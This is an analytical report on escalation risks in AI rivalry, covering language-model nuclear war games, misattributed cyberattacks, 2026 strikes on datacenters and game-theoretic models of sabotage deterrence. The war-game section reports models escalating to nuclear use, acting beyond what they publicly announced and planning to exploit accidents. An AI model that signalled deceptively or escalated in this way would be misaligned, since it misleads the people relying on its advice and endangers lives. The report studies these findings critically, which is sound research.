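Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs, so that attackers are less sure of success. Building on this, Schneider (2026) argues that centralised command networks can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones raise the risk of accidents.

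The teams faced no live opponent, and nobody worked out the consequences of their plans, so the game is evidence of how a cabinet might begin an exchange but not of how it would develop. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, to see whether even an extreme cyber weapon would matter.

A related set of games, reported in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, addressed rivalry over AI more directly. Players with at least ten years of national-security experience managed a crisis with a rival whose use of AI varied. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But the games concerned AI that a rival already used for national security, so they are weak evidence about how leaders would react to a rival close to an AI breakthrough.

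### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers can run many rounds cheaply with language models, which lets them observe long exchanges in which each side responds to the other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

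In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each option but not its rank.

| Share of a model's games in which it reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
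|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Threats seldom worked, as opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear moves and 18 percent of those that reached tactical use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting position, which made up 7 percent of choices.

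The models' unreliable signals made matters worse. Claude did what it had announced in 84 percent of its low-level moves, which built trust, but 60 to 70 percent of its more serious moves went further than announced. Gemini's signals matched its actions only half the time.

Payne's simulation also had a small probability of replacing a model's chosen action with a harsher one, and it told only that model. These implementation errors occurred at least once in 86 percent of games. In the reasoning that Payne quotes, the models planned to profit from the errors instead of accepting punishment as a contrite player would. Gemini, for example, decided to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was.

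Two features of the design made recovery harder. Accidents only made moves harsher, so none could end a feud by chance. The models' memory of old moves faded, except for moves that went far beyond an opponent's stated intentions. An accident could look exactly like one of these moves and so stay in the other model's memory.

Accidents also caused two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both to all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes instead describe the result as GPT-5.2's choice. In the third case, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

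Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate against other models rose from 0 to 75 percent. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign just before the deadline. This resembles defection in the known last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

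The models' output referred to an "escalation ladder" and its "rungs", and treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a special threshold. The prompts contained the terms "escalation control" and "action rung" but did not explain Kahn's ideas. Payne takes this and similar patterns as support for Kahn, Schelling and Jervis. This support is weak because the models learned from text that very probably included these writers and their followers, so output that resembles Kahn's reasoning may only reflect how widely he was read.

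### The same kind of model, asked one question at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and repeated every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

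Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap. Part of it comes from counting whole games instead of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 28 percent of games that long. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent Payne observed. The rest of the gap probably comes from playing against an opponent, with territory to lose and a growing record of threats and deception.

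The studies also differ on how much pressure matters. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear threats and uses by at most 8 percentage points, far less than the change Payne found with deadlines. The difference may arise because being told of danger affects a model less than a rule under which it is about to lose.

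Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English.

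The models' answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed for only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and for 24 percent the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. This variation is a reason to doubt the distinct "personalities" that Payne describes, such as Claude as a "calculating hawk", since each pair of different models met only six times.

### Leaders and their advisers

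Neither study included people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security experts and language models, which are now old, the same crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues report more cautiously that models "can be" more aggressive, and note that the game had no nuclear options, so we can't tell from it whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models did.

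Schneider's human teams used them in 9 percent of games in the second scenario, but each team wrote a single plan for it and never saw a reply. Having experts play Payne's simulation, with the same accidents and deadlines, would be a much better comparison.

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who would run a nuclear crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because of their training text. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

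Like language models, people in war games face no real consequences, but they bring professional habits, fears and loyalties that a real cabinet would share, and they have to persuade one another. One team in Schneider's games overruled and "impeached" its head of state, who had pushed for nuclear use. A model's choices are evidence about leaders only by analogy, so where human and model results conflict, the human results should count for more in predicting what governments would do.

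The model results apply more directly to AI systems that advise leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive. An official who dislikes a model's advice could ask again and get a different answer. A model trained mostly on writing about resolve might also present retaliation as the normal response to a suspected attack.

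When the evidence of an attack is weak, the best advice may be to investigate first. The benchmark's fixed options did not include asking for more information, so it couldn't measure how often a model would recommend that.

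## Case histories of misread, misattributed and reciprocated attacks

In several incidents, governments or officers investigated, or at least waited, before answering an attack they had misread. Such cases can show that a kind of error happens and how people dealt with it, but not how often it happens, partly because unnoticed sabotage goes unrecorded.

### Sabotage mistaken for bad engineering

While the Stuxnet worm was damaging centrifuges at Natanz, Iran suspected its suppliers, its engineers or domestic saboteurs, so it had no foreign attacker to retaliate against. According to Baliga and colleagues, European security researchers, rather than Iran, found the worm because it was infecting computers worldwide, although it was set to do damage only under conditions matching those at Natanz.

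Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. From late 2011, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and in August 2012 malware wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many analysts see both attacks as Iran's reply to Stuxnet. A leaked 2013 memo from the US National Security Agency described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. The link to Stuxnet itself is less certain, because Western governments were also tightening sanctions at the time and other malware had hit Iran's oil industry in April 2012.

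If these attacks were a reply, several things kept the exchange from escalating. More than a year passed between the worm's discovery in 2010 and the first bank attacks, so neither government was making decisions in the middle of a crisis. The bank attacks cost money but destroyed nothing. The United States brought criminal charges against seven Iranians only in 2016, after the two countries had reached a nuclear agreement. It may also have replied in secret, which the public record would not show.

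Historians can study Stuxnet only because it spread beyond Natanz. If it had not, Iran might have gone on replacing parts. Suppose victims notice one act of sabotage in five and retaliate after half of those. A historian who studied only the noticed acts would conclude that half of all sabotage leads to retaliation, when the true figure is one in ten.

### The wrong culprit

In 1998, someone began taking sensitive data from US military networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action in support of UN weapons inspections in Iraq. American investigators named the intrusions Solar Sunrise, and the timing made Iraq the obvious suspect. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, but this was only weak evidence against Iraq. Most of the suspicion probably came from the approaching conflict, as the attribution models would predict.

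The intruders were taking data, not disabling weapons, so the United States had time to keep investigating. It traced them to the three teenagers before it could wrongly punish Iraq. The timing was also lucky, because if the dispute over inspections had led to air strikes that month, the intrusions might have been remembered as Iraqi preparation for war.

The opposite mistake occurred in 2016, after hackers broke into the servers of the Democratic National Committee. Early accounts blamed a lone Romanian who called himself Guccifer 2.0. US authorities later determined that Russian security agencies had been posing as him. Unlike the 1998 error, which put an innocent party at risk of retaliation, this one protected Russia, because a government that thinks it is dealing with one hacker has no state to retaliate against.

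Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to disguise its cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, so that North Korea would be blamed. North Korea was a believable culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures, as Baliga and colleagues point out. But North Korea had sent athletes to the Games, and the two Koreas marched together at the ceremony. South Korea was trying to improve relations, and the attack caused disruption but no deaths, so the government had little reason to retaliate even if it had been fooled. Within weeks, American officials were blaming Russia.

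The same disguise would have been more dangerous a year earlier, when North Korea was testing long-range missiles. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East, where victims are more likely to blame Iran and want revenge.

### Alarms with no attack behind them

Before the 2018 midterm elections, the Democratic National Committee mistook a simulated attack by the Michigan Democratic Party for a real Russian one. The committee reported its suspicion to the FBI and discovered the mistake within days. As a political party, it had no means of retaliating against Russia.

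The alarm was also unusually easy to correct, because the people who caused it knew the truth and had every reason to admit it. Russia could only have denied involvement, which it would also have done if guilty. In the hypothetical case, nobody could have come forward to explain the failed training run.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

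Petrov's first reason, that a real attack would be unlikely to begin with so few missiles, was strong. Suppose the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 (both figures are invented). An alarm is then real about 1 percent of the time. If only one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms show so few, the chance that this alarm is real falls to about 0.05 percent.

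The spiral model would have predicted trouble in September 1983, because mistrust was very high. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm. His doubts about a fairly new warning system seem to have influenced him more than his view of American intentions. He later said he had never been sure he was right, and a different officer might have reported an attack.

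Every nuclear false alarm that historians can study ended without a nuclear war. A false alarm that started one might have destroyed the archives and killed most of the historians, so the surviving cases may make restraint look more reliable than it is.

### Datacenters in the Gulf

Cyber incidents have occasionally led to quick, violent replies. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with direct military force. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, and Israel was confident about who the hackers were. The fighting was also already under way and the attackers were known in 2026, when states at war began to attack datacenters openly.

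In March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in September, Amazon gave up on restoring data held only at two of these sites. It adds that most customers had recovered by using backups or moving to other regions.

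The sites belonged to an American company, but two other countries hosted them and bore the damage and the risk of more. The Emirates are reportedly reviewing plans for a much larger AI campus that Iran has also threatened. In October, Iran's security chief warned that datacenters and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. The March strikes made this deterrent threat credible. Everyone could also see whether its condition had been met, which would not be true of a threat to retaliate for covert sabotage.

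### Russian and Ukrainian strikes on datacenters

Russia and Ukraine mostly announced their own strikes. On 6 October, Russia's Defence Ministry named four Ukrainian datacenters its forces had hit, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026). Two days later, Ukraine attacked a datacenter belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and President Volodymyr Zelensky then told journalists, "We hit back." The company that made the drones claimed responsibility for the next strike, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). The same article dates the start of Russia's campaign to mid-September.

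| Date in 2026 | Russian strikes | Ukrainian strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Campaign against datacenters begins | |
| 25–26 September | Two datacenters in Kyiv | |
| 6 October (announced) | Four datacenters | |
| 8–11 October | | Three Yandex datacenters |
| 14 October | | A datacenter of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank |
| 18 October | | A datacenter serving the social network VKontakte |
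| 19 October | A datacenter of the telecoms company Datagroup | |
| By late October | | The finance ministry's datacenter |
| 22 November (reported) | A telecoms company's datacenter | |
| 2–3 December | Two more datacenters | |

On 26 September, Russia's Defence Ministry justified its strikes on Ukrainian datacenters by claiming that the sites handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). A day later the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox", which suggests it also wanted civilians to feel the effects. The strikes had interrupted several television channels and left some people in Kyiv without internet access.

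Ukraine said it was retaliating. According to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026), Zelensky said that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian datacenters and was still doing so. Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that these strikes were the first on datacenters in Ukraine's campaign against the Russian economy. A Russian envoy called the Ukrainian strikes terrorist because the datacenters provided civilian services, but so did at least some of the datacenters Russia had hit.

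Retaliation may not have been Ukraine's only motive. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the strike on Sberbank as part of a series that appeared to target Russia's plans for AI. If Ukraine wanted to slow Russian AI anyway, Russia's strikes may have affected the timing of Ukraine's attack, or its justification, more than the decision to attack.

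The two sides could also disagree about who began the exchange. Ukraine could point to the strikes of September, or to 2022, when Russian cruise missiles hit its government datacenters among their first targets. Russia could point to Ukraine's earlier attacks on its oil refineries and on the warehouses of online retailers. Ukraine regarded the refinery attacks as a response to Russian strikes on its power grid, so tracing the exchange back leads to earlier attacks and eventually to Russia's invasion.

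### Was the reply proportionate, and did it deter?

Russia damaged or destroyed datacenters belonging to at least eight companies between late September and 8 October. From 8 to 18 October, Ukraine hit five datacenters used by three companies. Measured by the number of companies affected, Ukraine's reply was less than half the size of Russia's attacks, though other measures would give different ratios.

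The ratio may have been much higher when measured by damage. The Russian sites accounted for about 11 percent of the country's datacenter capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were running again by November, but full repairs could take up to six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3 percent of its cloud customers' affected data. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that Ukraine had limited its own losses by keeping critical data on servers in allied countries, while Russian rules require companies to store all data in Russia. Two sides can therefore do very unequal harm even when they trade strikes one for one.

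Russia continued its strikes after the reply. A day after the VKontakte strike, a Russian ballistic missile damaged a Datagroup datacenter so badly that the company could not restore it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Datagroup had kept all its services running from backup sites after the September strike. More strikes followed in November, according to AiF's *ВС РФ поразили серверные помещения ЦОД и объекты НПЗ на Украине* (2026), and on 3 December, according to Zvezda's *Российские дроны поразили центр обработки данных в Киевской области* (2026).

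CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports that Russia's Defence Ministry justified a strike on 2 December by saying that Ukraine used the datacenter to process intelligence and satellite images, much as it had said in September. Only Ukraine described its strikes as replies, so this may have been a one-sided reply to a campaign that would have continued anyway, rather than a retaliation spiral. However, governments do not always give their real reasons, and the timing of the 19 October strike also fits retaliation.

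Accurate attribution was not enough to deter Russia from attacking Ukraine's datacenters. Ukraine was already striking Russian refineries and warehouses, so Russia would have suffered heavy attacks even if it had left the datacenters alone. Rivals at peace have more to lose from a first strike, so a clear threat to retaliate should deter them more. The failure of deterrence in this war is therefore weak evidence that it would fail between rivals at peace.

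The strikes also had little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, according to one estimate cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Neither side in this war stood to lose a technological lead, so the case can't show how a leading AI power would respond to an attack that took away its lead.

### A broken threshold

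Attacks on datacenters became more common within months of the Iranian strikes. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October. In Lenta.ru's *Раскрыты мотивы ударов ВСУ по российским дата-центрам* (2026), the Russian political scientist Yury Kolotaev suggested that the strikes on Amazon may have influenced Ukraine's choice of targets. He called each new strike another step up the escalation ladder. This fits Kahn's warning that a threshold is hard to restore once someone has broken it. But datacenters have also become more valuable to armies and economies, which could have made them targets even without the Iranian precedent.

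In both the Gulf and Ukraine, attacks on datacenters came after the war had begun. This is nearly the reverse of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for AI rivals, in which physical attacks on datacenters come before wider hostilities.

An attack outside the war zones again raised doubts about who was responsible. On 18 October, someone reportedly tried to set fire to a datacenter in Vilnius, Lithuania, and some people claimed that Russia had commissioned the attack. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for the satellite internet service Starlink. Even if the claims about Russia are correct, Lithuania would have to decide whether the target was datacenters or Ukraine's communications before it could choose a proportionate reply.

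## What the models say about sabotage between AI rivals

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked datacenters during wars that had already begun. Under MAIM, states at peace would threaten such attacks, and milder ones, to stop a rival from using AI to dominate them. The proposal depends on what states can see, what sabotage can achieve and how the victim responds.

### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in reply to critics. It has five steps.

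1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could overwhelm its rivals and might even defeat their nuclear deterrents.
2. Rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully.
3. The likeliest route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. This could turn a small lead into a huge one, or end with nobody in control.
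4. Rivals can detect and disrupt such a project because it needs large datacenters, which are hard to hide, and because most laboratories have lax security.
5. States that expect sabotage will avoid bids for dominance and have a reason to negotiate limits and inspections.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, assuming the United States leads, and estimates how likely each is. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70 percent). If so, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's estimates, but they show how someone can think each step is likely and still doubt the conclusion.

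Critics question whether superintelligence would bring dominance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with many advantages taking years to become useful. Delaney adds that dozens of nuclear warheads might survive even an AI-assisted first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive if recursive AI development made research much faster.

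Fear of dominance is enough to cause a spiral, though. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the risk of preventive attack may rise if rivals believe a decisive advantage is possible, even if it technically isn't.

### Whether a rival could see a bid coming

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example of a false alarm. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The opposite error would be to miss a powerful new model design until it was too late.

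Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors:

- Chips and datacenters are unreliable measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than leading American ones.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence services can report it.
- Many laboratories at many sites do the work.
- A spy who monitors a project looks much like a spy who steals from it.

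Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, with or without MAIM. That is partly right, since a frightened state might attack without any doctrine. But a doctrine that approves sabotage on suspicion makes a misreading more likely to lead to an attack.

They also argue that vague thresholds can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks because everyone can see a blackout, while a recursion would happen inside a datacenter and could look like ordinary research until a late stage.

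### Whether sabotage would work

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project. The victim could rebuild a datacenter, move training elsewhere or put the hardware underground. It could also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

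Even reliable sabotage may be a weak deterrent. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little to lose by going ahead.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 points, a ruined project wastes 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability s. A bid for dominance then yields 100(1 − s) − 10s on average, so it is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than about 91 percent of the time. If successful sabotage also destroyed 50 points' worth of the bidder's other assets, a success rate of 63 percent would be enough to deter the bid. But attacks on unrelated assets are at the top of the escalation ladder for AI, so strengthening the threat this way also makes war more likely.

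Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter. Sabotage delays the rival, and protecting a project uses money that would otherwise pay for research. They also argue that a rival reveals its intentions if it keeps hardening its project and refuses to negotiate. This inference is less certain, because a state that feared sabotage would harden its datacenters even if it had no plans to dominate anyone.

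### Prevention and revenge

MAIM relies more on the threat of prevention than on the threat of revenge. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and say that it depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state disrupts a project because it considers the project an imminent threat, and the risk of sabotage can deter the project's owner even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

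This changes which models apply to the first attack. The saboteur has to judge what a project is for rather than identify an attacker. The inspection game still applies if we replace the attack with a bid for dominance and the alarm with an intelligence report.

Let L be the loss from a rival's successful bid, c what a state expects to lose by carrying out sabotage (including through escalation), s the probability that sabotage works and β the probability that the project really is a bid. Sabotage is worthwhile if βsL is greater than c. If L is 100 and c is 10, a state with perfectly reliable sabotage should act when it is more than 10 percent sure that the project is a bid. The threshold rises to 20 percent if sabotage works half the time, and to 40 percent if it works a quarter of the time. Unreliable sabotage therefore makes mistaken attacks less tempting, but it also makes the threat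 of sabotage a weaker deterrent.

Nothing in MAIM prevents a victim of sabotage from retaliating. After the sabotage, the victim has to decide whether its project failed by accident, who was responsible and how to respond. The forgiving strategies, the attribution models and the response ratio are all relevant to these decisions.

Attribution also affects whether sabotage can serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal growing alarm with gradually stronger interventions. A victim that blames bad chips receives no warning, and one that blames a third state may retaliate against that state.

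### A suspicious training failure

If AI rivals threatened to sabotage each other, every serious training failure would raise suspicion. Suppose that 2 percent of such failures are sabotage, and that investigators flag 90 percent of the sabotage and 5 percent of the accidents. Out of 1,000 failures, 20 are sabotage and 980 are accidents. The investigators flag 18 acts of sabotage and 49 accidents, so 18 of the 67 flagged failures, or about 27 percent, are sabotage.

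The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the rule for replying.

| Rule | Acts of sabotage that draw a reply (of 20) | Accidents that draw a reply (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to every flagged failure, as in tit-for-tat | 18 | 49 |
| Let a third of flagged failures pass at random, as in generous tit-for-tat | 12 | About 33 |
| Reply only when at least 50 percent sure | 0 | 0 |
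| Reply only if a second, independent investigation agrees | About 16 | 2 or 3 |

Generosity prevents a third of the mistaken retaliations and shortens the feuds that follow the rest, but almost three-quarters of all retaliations still hit rivals that did nothing. Contrite tit-for-tat does no better than ordinary tit-for-tat, because it accepts retaliation without hitting back only when it has committed an offence, and a wrongly blamed rival has not.

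The 50 percent rule avoids every mistake at first but encourages sabotage. If the number of accidents stayed the same, rivals could increase sabotage from 20 acts to about 54 before a flagged failure was as likely to be sabotage as an accident. A government using this rule would therefore have to keep checking whether the base rate had changed.

Tit-for-two-tats would retaliate only after two flagged failures in a row. If acts of sabotage are isolated and unrelated, there is still about a 53 percent chance that both failures were accidents. The rule works better against a sustained campaign, but it leaves the first attack unanswered.

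A second investigation of the same failure is much more useful. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, a failure that both flag is sabotage about 87 percent of the time. Real investigations would seldom be fully independent, because two teams reading the same damaged logs could make the same mistake.

Even the 87 percent figure is the chance of sabotage by anyone, not by a particular rival. If the main rival carries out 60 percent of all sabotage, and the evidence does not point to anyone in particular, the chance that the main rival sabotaged the run is about 52 percent. After a single investigation, that chance is only 16 percent.

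Mistaken retaliation can also make later suspicions more accurate. Suppose the state retaliates for all 49 flagged accidents, and half of the innocent targets respond by secretly sabotaging one of its training runs. The state then faces about 44 acts of sabotage alongside its next 980 accidents, instead of 20, and the chance that a flagged failure is sabotage rises from 27 to about 45 percent. Officials might take this as proof that they had been right about their rivals, although their own policy had caused much of the sabotage.

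### Where AI rivalry departs from the models

In most repeated-game models, the players have a long future in which to punish each other. An AI race might have few rounds, and a decisive win could end it. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation deters defection if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. If a winning move raises the temptation payoff, T, from 5 to 50, that chance must be at least about 96 percent. If the rivalry has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, the threat fails if T is above 21.

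Hidden progress also makes it hard to predict when the last round will come, so two states with the same interests could respond very differently to the same incident if only one thought the end was near.

The models also usually include only states, but criminals might sabotage a training run for ransom, and an employee might do it out of anger or conviction. Barnett and Scher note that mutual sabotage threats require security strong enough to keep AI models from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to spy on projects and disrupt them. No such level of security may exist, since tools and techniques spread to non-state groups. Weak security also increases the number of suspects after every failure.

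A rival might also blame Washington for something a private company did on its own. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Speed matters most if states automate their replies. In the base-rate example, a system that struck after the first flag would hit about 20 times as many innocent targets as one that waited for a second investigation. Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and so tries to attack first. This can begin without any accident or sabotage. It is closer to the spiral model than to tit-for-tat, because each side acts on what it expects the other to do.

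### The pressure to move first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a related race in which the danger is that a state deploys advanced AI too early. Two states compete for a prize worth V. The first to deploy pays a cost I, and its AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the loser receives a share S of the prize. If it is not, both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are

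First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The other state: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position is better. Deploying first beats coming second when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). But deploying first has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because states in it race although they expect to lose by deploying.

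If S is 0, π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Doubling D to 200 raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without discouraging anyone. Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account because a state avoids the disaster by not striking first, so a larger D makes a first strike less attractive.

States that trust their own safety work more than their rival's have even more reason to hurry. If a state thinks its AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, the lower limit in the example falls from 12.5 to zero, so the state would prefer to deploy first however small the prize.

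The result depends on the assumption that someone will deploy. If V is 25, the first state to deploy gets −10 and the other gets −20, but both get 0 if neither deploys. As in a stag hunt, each state would wait if it were sure that the other would, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to wait.

Suppose a state thinks its rival will deploy with probability q if it waits. Waiting has an expected payoff of −20q, so deploying first is better only if q is above 50 percent. If D is 200, the payoffs are −30 for deploying first and −40 for coming second, so q has to be above 75 percent. A worse disaster therefore does discourage deployment when each state is unsure what the other will do.

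In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan acknowledges this result but argues that the model describes the period before a race begins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and stress that a state's own choices affect whether its rival races. Their view favours the version with q, although q could become very high late in a race.

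Tan's model has no option to sabotage. Adding one gives some support to MAIM. In the example with V at 25 and D at 100, suppose the rival is certain to deploy and a state loses 1 point by trying to stop it. Waiting and using sabotage is better than deploying first if sabotage works more than 55 percent of the time. If the risk of escalation raises the loss to 5 points, sabotage has to work more than 75 percent of the time. Sabotage can therefore reduce the pressure to race, but only if it is fairly reliable and the victim's response is mild.

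### What each remedy would change

Proposals for making AI rivalry safer act on different parts of the models.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident forensics | Fewer false alarms, and suspicions that both sides know about | The victim has to reveal technical secrets |
| Hotline | Fewer misunderstandings about the reason for a reply | A guilty state can also deny responsibility |
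| Waiting period | More accurate evidence before a reply | A rival might win during the wait |
| Announced thresholds | Less disagreement about how serious an act is | Rivals learn how much sabotage they can get away with |
| Inspection | Less doubt about whether a project is a bid for dominance | Inspectors might steal secrets or reveal that a rival is about to win |
| Stronger defences | A smaller loss from being attacked | They also protect a bid for dominance |
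| Credible promises of restraint | Less mistrust | A winner might break them |

The value of waiting depends on how close the race is. Suppose a mistaken reply does 10 points of harm and losing the race does 100. After one flagged failure, a second investigation prevents about 7 points of harm on average, because 73 percent of such failures are accidents and the investigation would identify nearly all of them. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing the race by more than about 7 percentage points. A government that expected a breakthrough within days might refuse to wait, so states would have to agree on the rule well before then.

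Inspection has worked for weapons that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system is dangerous. Counting and locating chips would be easier, but Arnold's objection about unreliable measures of progress would still apply.

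In Tan's analysis, reliable inspection calms both sides while neither is near success, but a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine inspection with an agreement to share the prize. In the earlier example, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives 40 percent of the prize. However, military dominance is harder to divide than profits, and the winner might no longer have a reason to share.

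Patell and Guest find the same weakness in promises of restraint. A penalty for breaking a promise that looks large today could seem trivial to a state that had gained overwhelming power, and a later government might have different aims. But they argue that a rival need not be fully reassured. For example, a rival might see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would gain it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy other states. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 10 percent. A promise that halved only the last figure would reduce the danger to 5 percent, which could be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

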